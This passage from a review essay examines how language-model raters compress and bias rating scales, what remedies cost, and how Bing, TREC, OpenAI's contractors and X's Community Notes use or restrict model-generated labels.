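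The errors at the two ends wouldn't change the result of a screening test, because the study treats a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment. A drawing scored 1 instead of 0 still counts as a sign of impairment, and one scored 4 instead of 5 still doesn't. These errors would matter more to a doctor tracking a patient's decline.

#### Performance ratings

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate how well the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies had performed in 2024. It rated about 60% of them "meets expectations", the middle of five labels, and almost never used the two lowest. When the researchers asked it to sort the executives into fifths, it placed only 0.2% in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the second-lowest.

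Human managers rate in much the same way. In the company data that Rilke and Sliwka collected from earlier studies, most employees received the middle rating or the one above it, and very few received the lowest two. GPT-5-mini could therefore pass a test of exchangeability with managers even though its ratings, like theirs, would give the company little information about who is doing badly.

Models that review research papers also score leniently and within a narrow range. In *GUIDE* (2025), the variance of ratings was 1.46 for human reviewers and 0.10 to 0.26 for models, and every model's average rating was higher than the humans'. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) found the same in five models that reviewed 1,000 papers. Yet GPT-5's alpha for one conference was 0.36, compared with 0.34 for the human reviewers, so a model can have an unusual spread of ratings without agreeing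 less with people.

#### Bengali posts

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, compared four models with human labels on 500 Bengali social media posts:

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Negative | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Positive | 94 | 96 | 31 | 11 | 11 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
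| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

Three of the four models labelled about 90% of the posts neutral, while Claude used that label about half as often as people did, so the average of 387 neutral posts doesn't represent any of the models. Raters with similar totals may also have chosen different posts. Claude found almost as many sarcastic posts as people did, but the four models agreed about sarcasm no better than chance on a larger shared sample.

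The instructions said to choose "neutral" when the sentiment was unclear and "no" when hatefulness or sarcasm was uncertain. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to these rules. That is plausible, but they didn't run the models without the rules. Claude and the human annotators also had these instructions, so at most the rules affected some raters much more than others.

### Errors in other directions

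Some models flag far too many posts, even though a tendency to avoid strong labels should make models miss offensive ones. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on tweets. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. Mistral labelled 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen labelled 53%.

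All three models labelled too many tweets about abortion as taking no position, which Kotte calls neutrality bias. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 28% as opposed and the other two models 44%. A researcher who used Zephyr's labels could easily mistake a set of tweets that mostly opposed abortion for a balanced one.

Zephyr correctly estimated that 43% of the tweets were hateful, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and each kind of error affected about 13.6% of all tweets. Checking only the total would have overstated how accurately Zephyr labelled individual tweets.

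#### Severe essay graders

Models aren't always more lenient than people, either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower scores than the human graders, by an average of 23 to 189 points depending on the model. All the models tested on four sets of English essays were also harsher than people. Whether models are lenient or harsh may depend on how people usually write about the thing being rated, since public comment on chief executives is often flattering while teachers' comments usually point out mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation.

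On the Brazilian essays, the models also appeared to use a narrower range of scores than the human graders. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. But part of this is regression to the mean. Some essays are in the top fifth because their human grader was generous, so any independent grader would tend to score them lower.

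Sunkavalli checked for regression to the mean on the English essays, each scored by two trained people. He sorted the essays by one person's scores and compared the models' scores with the other person's. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets. The compression disappeared on another set, and on the fourth the models spread their scores more widely than people did. The clock-drawing study has no second set of human scores, so regression to the mean could explain some of its compression too.

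### Separating the causes

#### Missing evidence

A rater with weak evidence should stay close to the average. Rilke and Sliwka show this with data from an experiment in which online workers typed out text from 100 distorted images, ten to a page. Raters saw a worker's result on one random page and estimated the worker's score on all ten pages. They also knew the average worker got 42.5% right. A single page is a noisy sample, so the best estimate lies between the page score and the average.

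GPT-5-mini's estimates closely followed this formula:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page score

GPT-5-mini gives a worker with 30% on the page a rating of 36, and one with 80% a rating of 62. Both ratings are closer to the middle than the page scores, as they should be, and nearly match the best possible estimates. People responded similarly to the page score on average, but their individual ratings varied widely. They also rated workers about 10 points higher when the rating determined a bonus, while GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change. The model's average error was 9 points smaller than people's without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one.

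Some clustering is therefore a correct response to uncertainty. For the chief executives, GPT-5-mini had only a name, a company and whatever it had learned in training. But even good estimates understate the spread of the true values. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the estimates have half the standard deviation of the true values, so a researcher who uses them to measure inequality between workers will underestimate it.

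#### Scale conventions

More evidence doesn't help a model spread its ratings across a scale if the labels are vague. When GPT-5-mini rated the same workers from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it still gave 56.5% of them the middle label, even though it had been given the average and the standard deviation. When Rilke and Sliwka defined each of the five labels as a fifth of the workforce, the clustering and leniency disappeared. The model and the evidence were the same, so the undefined labels must have caused much of the clustering.

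The numbers on a scale also affect how models spread their labels. Jo and colleagues had models rate the toxicity of comments on continuous scales. On scales that started at 0 or 1, the models put 12% to 22% of the comments in the top third. On scales centred on zero, such as −5 to +5, they put 47% to 52% in the top third. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" and so made little use of the negative half of the scale. Negative numbers affect people's ratings too. In a 1991 survey experiment that Jo and colleagues cite, respondents chose the lower half of a −5 to +5 scale less often than the lower half of a 0 to 10 scale.

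Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it allowed decimals, moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. The figure was 8% to 10% for sentiment but 29% to 40% for toxicity. Some of this movement comes from rounding. A score of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 falls in the middle third, but a model limited to whole numbers would probably answer 2, which falls in the bottom third.

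These experiments show that models respond to scale conventions, but they don't show that models learned those conventions from ratings in their training text. A model could also infer what a negative toxicity score should mean from the prompt alone.

#### Trained caution

Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive or reckless answers, and this training may also make them avoid extreme ratings. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by removing the medical terms from their prompt. If those terms had made GPT-5 cautious, it should have given more extreme scores without them. Instead, the share of perfect drawings it scored as a 5 fell from 22% to 5%.

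Kotte did the opposite, adding language about safety and fairness to the prompt. The estimated share of tweets opposing abortion fell from 44% to 37% for Mistral and from 28% to 25% for Zephyr, but rose from 44% to 46% for Qwen. Both experiments test whether particular words trigger caution, so they don't rule out that a model learned in training to be cautious whatever the prompt says.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives more direct evidence on training, but not on ratings. It compares Qwen3-14B before and after the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Ten answers to the same question fell into 9.3 distinct groups on average before this training and 3.6 after it. This drop in variety doesn't show which part of a rating scale the trained model would use, because a model that always gives the same rating could just as well always give an extreme one. Having both versions rate the same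 items would show how training changes their use of the scale.

#### Choosing the most likely label

Suppose a model considers each of 1,000 claims 30% likely to be false, 45% likely to be mixed and 25% likely to be true. If it always gives the most likely label, it will call every claim mixed. If it samples from these probabilities, it will produce roughly the right spread. But if the probabilities are 40% false, 20% mixed and 40% true, always giving the most likely label means choosing a label at one end of the scale. A model that always gives the most likely label will therefore overuse that label, which need not be the middle one.

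Three of the models fit this pattern on the Bengali posts. People labelled 63% of the posts neutral and 91% not hateful, and the models used both labels even more often. The abortion tweets don't fit as well, because opposition was by far the most common position but all three models used that label too rarely. They could still have been choosing the most likely label if, by their own estimates, most tweets were neutral.

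Li and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks an answer. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 barely changed how well Llama and Gemini agreed with people on the 0 to 5 scale. Sunkavalli found that changing the temperature moved average essay scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000. Neither reports whether a higher temperature made the spread of labels more like people's. Even if it did, the extra variation might be random, which would make the overall spread more realistic without improving individual labels.

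### Remedies and their costs

#### Rubrics and examples

Jo and colleagues gave models a rubric that broke each concept into several parts, such as insults and threats for toxicity. With the rubric, scores were just as sensitive to the scale as before. On political leaning, the rubric lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.51, though this matters little because the reference labels described outlets.

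Scored examples helped more. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 five drawings for each score, it gave a 5 to 52% of the perfect drawings, up from 22%. The improvement at the bottom of the scale was small, from 35% to 41%. Someone has to score the 30 examples first, and including them in every prompt makes each rating more expensive.

Reducing clustering can make another bias worse. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), Qwen's ratings of videos were more clustered than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43, while Gemini's were too low, averaging 2.66 compared with people's 3.51. Giving the models examples and having them reason step by step both reduced the clustering, but the reasoning pushed both models' averages further down. Gemini still ranked the videos more like people did, with a correlation of 0.38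 compared with Qwen's 0.24.

#### Rating several items together

GPT-5-mini used more of the scale when it rated job applications in groups. Rilke and Sliwka had it write applications at five levels of quality, then rate them in a separate session. On the ordinary scale, its average error was 0.75 levels when it rated applications singly and 0.51 when it rated five at a time. When the researchers defined the labels as fifths and had it rate in groups of five, it gave each label to about 20% of the applications. The task may have been easier because GPT-5-mini had written the differences in quality itself.

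Group rating was less useful for the chief executives. Ratings became more varied but also more lenient, and GPT-5-mini still placed only 0.8% in the bottom fifth. A person's rating may also depend on who else is in the group, which would be hard to defend to an employee compared with four outstanding colleagues.

#### Binary questions

A yes-or-no question removes the middle label, but it can introduce a different bias. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models from 2024 judge news headlines while imitating survey respondents. The share of positive judgements depended heavily on the question:

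| Question | Judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rate the headline from 1 to 6 (4 or higher counts as positive) | 39.9% |
| Choose between two arbitrary letters for positive and negative | 24.6% |
| Is this headline positive? | 23.2% |
| Is this headline negative? | 59.3% |

The models tended to answer "no" to both versions of the yes-or-no question, so reversing the question changed the result by 36 percentage points. A researcher can ask both versions and send contradictory answers to a person, but this doubles the number of model runs. Binary labels also can't show whether a headline is mildly or extremely negative.

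#### Abstaining or answering in words

In the Bengali study, "neutral" covered both posts without sentiment and posts whose sentiment was unclear. An "unclear" label would separate the two, but dropping the items that receive such a label can skew the results. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are true, and a model abstains on 200, of which 150 are false. Even if it labels the other 800 perfectly, 56% of them will be true. The model also has to abstain on the right items, and the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested on PolitiFact claims were bad at detecting when they lacked the necessary evidence.

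Another option is to let the model describe its judgement in words and then convert the description to a number, but the conversion can add its own bias. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), models read fans' comments about an experience and inferred the ratings the fans had given. For all four combinations of prompt and model, the inferred ratings were too low, by 0.83 to 1.18 points on average. They improved modestly when the prompt told the model to follow the overall verdict and not to penalise isolated complaints too heavily.

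If a model gives a probability for each label, a researcher can keep all the probabilities instead of a single answer. But averaging them into one score hides how the labels are spread. In the 40/20/40 case, the average is 1, or "mixed", though most people chose one of the ends.

#### Recalibration on human labels

Sunkavalli had more success correcting scores after the models had given them. He used a small set of essays with human scores to estimate each model's bias, then applied the correction to other essays. The typical error, weighted towards large errors, was 191 points without correction. Subtracting the average bias reduced it to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays and 160 with 100. A straight-line adjustment, which can also stretch or shrink the scale, reduced it to 154.

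This is a large improvement for little human work, but it wouldn't make the models safe to use for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite at first failed essays that the human graders had passed in 56% of all cases. Correction with 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the model then passed 16% that the human graders had failed, so it still got roughly a quarter of the essays wrong. The developer also has to repeat the correction when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores drop suddenly even though its students' writing hadn't got worse.

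Sunkavalli also tried matching the whole distribution, so that a model's top 10% of essays received the scores of the human graders' top 10%, and so on. This gave the models' scores the same spread as people's, but the typical error was 178 points, worse than simply subtracting the bias. He attributes this to overfitting. It is also roughly what one would expect with unlimited human scores. If σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and r is their correlation with the model's, the typical errors are:

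best straight-line adjustment: σ√(1 − r²)

adjustment that matches the human spread: σ√(2 − 2r)

The less accurate a model is, the closer it has to keep its scores to the average to minimise its errors. Widening the scores to match the spread of human scores makes individual scores less accurate. On the Brazilian essays, human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points and a correlation of about 0.52 with the model's scores, which gives a root-mean-square error of 154 points with the narrower range and 176 with the wider one. A teacher grading essays should therefore accept the narrower range, while a researcher who wants to know how much students differ needs the wider one, or needs to correct the overall estimate using a random sample of human scores.

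## Model raters in working annotation pipelines

For its search engine, Bing, Microsoft uses a relatively small set of human labels to choose a model rater, which then does most of the labelling. By contrast, companies that collect ratings for OpenAI dismiss people who let a model do their work. Both practices make sense for the companies, but neither is strong evidence about whether model labels are as good as human ones.

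### Search relevance at Bing

A relevance label records how useful a web page is for a particular search. Search companies use these labels to compare ranking methods and to train new ones. The searcher knows best what she wanted, but companies usually pay other people to judge which pages would be useful to her.

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft handed much of this guessing to GPT-4. They first asked employees, contractors and members of the public to mark results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. This gave them about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. They then looked for the prompt whose labels best matched these preferences, and compared its labels with those of paid labellers:

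| Labeller | Accuracy | Labels in a given time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 | 1/20 |

This tests preference labels well because the reference is the searcher's own opinion. But the paper gives no absolute accuracy for Bing. If typical crowd workers ordered 60% of pairs correctly and the percentages are relative, employees would get about 74% right and GPT-4 about 77%.

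Choosing the prompt that best matches searchers' judgements could also make the model look more accurate than it is. Thomas and colleagues checked for this on 3,000 labelled documents from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. They picked the best prompt on half of the documents and tested it on the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. The chosen prompt beat the basic prompt every time.

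Agreement with TREC's assessors depended heavily on the prompt, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. Having the model score a page's topic and trustworthiness before its overall relevance raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to simulate several raters lowered kappa by 0.13. Rewording the best prompt produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some versions did better.

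Bing therefore still needs trained assessors, who relabel a sample of the items the model recently labelled every week. A team investigates any change in how often the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team agrees with the model about as often as with the assessors.

Retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels produced about six months' worth of normal improvement in one step. This is close to the strictest test of replacement, which measures the final result, but the paper doesn't explain how Microsoft measured the improvement. The result would be less convincing if the same model had judged the improvement.

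### The dispute over human relevance judgements

Many researchers who build public tests of search systems don't want to follow Microsoft. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5's labels ranked systems much as human labels did, but still warned against dropping human assessors.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used UMBRELA, an open tool that reproduces Microsoft's method, to label results from 77 entries to a TREC 2024 competition. They compared the resulting ranking of entries with the one from NIST's assessors using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over 27 queries, τ was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed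 on only about 5.5% of pairs.

Individual labels matched less well. UMBRELA and the assessors both labelled 263 passages "perfectly relevant", but UMBRELA also gave that label to 384 passages that the assessors labelled only "highly relevant". On single queries, τ averaged 0.55. Much of the disagreement evidently averaged out over many passages and queries, so the model could be adequate for ranking systems even if its individual labels were often wrong.

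Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that agreement is weakest among the best entries, where researchers need it most because they usually want to show that a new search method beats the best existing ones. Among the top 20 entries, τ fell to 0.51, which means the rankings disagreed on about 24% of pairs. But the best entries are also close together, so a second group of assessors might have reversed many of the same pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues couldn't afford a second group, so nobody knows how much of the 24% is due to the model.

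#### Systems that contain their own judge

Clarke and Dietz's better argument is that a search system can use the judging model's own ratings. One team deliberately built an entry that ranked passages by GPT-4o's judgements. It came fifth in UMBRELA's ranking and 28th in the ranking based on human judgements.

They also simulated what would happen if every entry used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Twelve entries then scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA judged them, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. Among the top five, UMBRELA's ranking and the human ranking disagreed on seven of the ten pairs (τ = −0.40). The reordering did improve the results as judged by people, so UMBRELA was useful as part of a search system, but its scores could no longer distinguish the best systems once they all used it.

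Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues more generally that no system can score better than the answer key. If a model writes the key, a better system will lose points wherever it corrects the model's mistakes. (Soboroff works at NIST and is also a co-author of the UMBRELA study.)

The same is true of a key written by people, as Soboroff acknowledges. A score below 100% also doesn't necessarily put systems in the wrong order. Suppose the key is right about 80% of documents, one system about 90% and another about 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the first system matches the key on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of documents and the second on 71%, so the key ranks them correctly although both are more accurate than it is. But a third system that uses the same model as the key will match it on 100% of documents and rank first, despite being right about only 80%.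 The main danger is therefore that systems share the key's errors, which is likely if developers build search systems on the same few models.

Website owners could also exploit a model's errors. Soboroff cites evidence that models often judge an irrelevant passage relevant when it contains words from the query, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) warns that a model can be misled into calling an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant".

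Soboroff would accept a model as judge if it had information that the systems it judges lack, such as human labels for the same queries. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used a similar arrangement. The organisers had planned for NIST's assessors to grade answers from the best of more than 1,000 simulated specialist models. When that plan fell through, they obtained reference answers to 37 questions from NIST and had GPT-5 compare every model's answer with them.

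People still judged relevance in another 2025 competition, which Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. Assessors scored each passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts of a long query it answered, and the organisers checked automatic labels against these scores.

### Why AI companies still pay people

OpenAI employs contractors through outside companies to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, including on whether they flatter the user too much. Some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three of the contractors for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media. Two of the three said that people had lost this work for using AI.

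The rules also bar reviewers who check other contractors' work from using AI, even Grammarly or a translation tool, and from using AI detectors, because these "are not reliable". Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

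OpenAI would have reason to ban contractors from using AI even if it didn't consider people better raters. Some of these projects reportedly pay $50 an hour or more, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, and OpenAI can run its own models for far less. A contractor who submits ChatGPT's ratings is selling OpenAI something it already has. Human labels can be worth paying for even if they are no more accurate, because people make different mistakes from the model.

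A rule against AI use doesn't stop people from giving careless or dishonest ratings. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

#### From rating answers to writing criteria

Companies increasingly want specialists for annotation work. Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a PhD, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. In Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a former xAI employee describes her job as "being an editor of a robot". She traced how the company's chatbot, Grok, had arrived at its answers and corrected invented facts, which takes more skill than choosing the better of two answers.

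Specialists also write the criteria that a model then applies, as physicians did for HealthBench. This greatly reduces the cost of using an expert for each answer. Suppose a doctor charges $150 an hour and takes an hour to write the criteria for one question. If the developer uses a model to grade 5,000 answers to that question during training, the doctor's work costs three cents an answer. If she graded each answer herself in five minutes, it would cost $12.50 an answer, or $62,500 in total.

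This division of labour keeps people where the model is most likely to lack knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee them work. Google's contractor laid off about 200 raters in September 2025, and some of the remaining raters feared they were training their own replacement.

### Human labels that come from models

Cox's sources suggest that hidden AI use is common, but three interviews are too few to estimate a rate. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, the rate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy text cut the rate roughly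 in half.

These figures are for a writing task, and the rate may be lower when a worker only has to click a label. But hidden use would be harder to detect in labelling, because a click contains no telltale phrases or punctuation.

Even a moderate rate can make a model look better than people. Suppose two people give the same label 60% of the time, and a model also agrees with a person 60% of the time. Now suppose a third of the "human" raters secretly copy that model's labels:

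| | Everyone labels honestly | A third copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a rater | 60% | 73% |
| Two raters with each other | 60% | 64% |

The model now seems clearly better than a human rater, although it has not changed. The effect is smaller if the workers use a different model, but different models often make similar mistakes.

To avoid labels that human raters produced with a language model's help, researchers can use labels from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Both datasets in He and colleagues' substitution test are old enough. However, old public labels are also the ones a model is most likely to have seen in training. A new dataset avoids that problem, but someone must supervise its raters.

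### When annotators see the model's answer

Some projects openly have a model suggest labels for people to check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

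| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. Workers accepted most of the suggestions even when told they came from AI. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but didn't save any time, though they spent some of the extra seconds answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

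The changes were large enough to affect both a study's findings and a model's test score. The majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text.

Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since a tired worker can easily overlook one of 20 options. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to check this. A future experiment could include deliberately wrong suggestions and measure how often people accept them.

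Model labels may influence trained assessors too. In one part of the TREC 2024 study, NIST's assessors saw UMBRELA's label for each passage. The average per-query τ was 0.72, compared with 0.62 when they judged similarly filtered passages without the labels. The two conditions used different queries, so this difference is only suggestive. But the assessors overruled the model quite often, for example by raising 75 passages from "related" to "perfectly relevant".

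Bing's weekly audit could be vulnerable to the same effect. If the assessors can see the model's labels, a low disagreement rate might only mean that the assessors accepted those labels. Thomas and colleagues don't specify whether the assessors can see them.

### AI-written Community Notes

The social network X also uses models first and people second on questions of fact, but there the people decide what to publish. Its Community Notes programme lets users add notes to misleading posts, and since July 2025, X has also allowed AI systems to propose them. X shows a note publicly only if enough people with different viewpoints rate it helpful.

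Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's earlier name, give the formula behind this:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, i_n is how helpful the note is, and f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The program fits these values to past ratings, and a note appears only if its i_n reaches a threshold. Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other, and 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second approve of a note. Its overall approval is 74%, but the formula attributes much of that to shared viewpoint and scores the note as if its approval were closer to 50%.

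This protects against one-sided notes better than a majority vote does, but not against errors that both sides share, such as the general tendency to overrate claims, which Soprano found among crowd workers.

Raters may also prefer a well-written note to an accurate one. In *Supernotes* (2024), De and colleagues had a model combine existing notes into a new one, and people preferred it to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time, though it may not have been more accurate. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues propose training models on people's ratings of model-written notes, but acknowledge that this could make polished, misleading notes more likely to win approval.

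### What adoption can show

An organisation can sensibly use a model that is less accurate than its human raters. Suppose a human label costs $1 and is wrong 10% of the time, while a model label costs five cents (the cost ratio Microsoft reports) and is wrong 15% of the time. The model saves 95 cents and adds 0.05 errors per label on average, so it is the better choice if an error costs less than $0.95 / 0.05 = $19. A mislabelled search result probably costs Bing far less than that, but a missed danger in medical advice could cost far more.

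Adopting model raters is evidence that an organisation finds the cost and risk acceptable, and this includes developers who train chatbots on model feedback. Adoption is stronger evidence of label quality when the organisation regularly checks the labels against an independent source, as Microsoft does with searchers' own judgements. The TREC organisers turned to GPT-5 after their plan for human grading fell through, so their choice is little evidence of how well it grades.

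The person who decides to use a model may also not be the one who bears the consequences of its errors. A crowd worker who pastes a task into ChatGPT saves time and collects the same fee, while the researcher who hired her gets the bad data.
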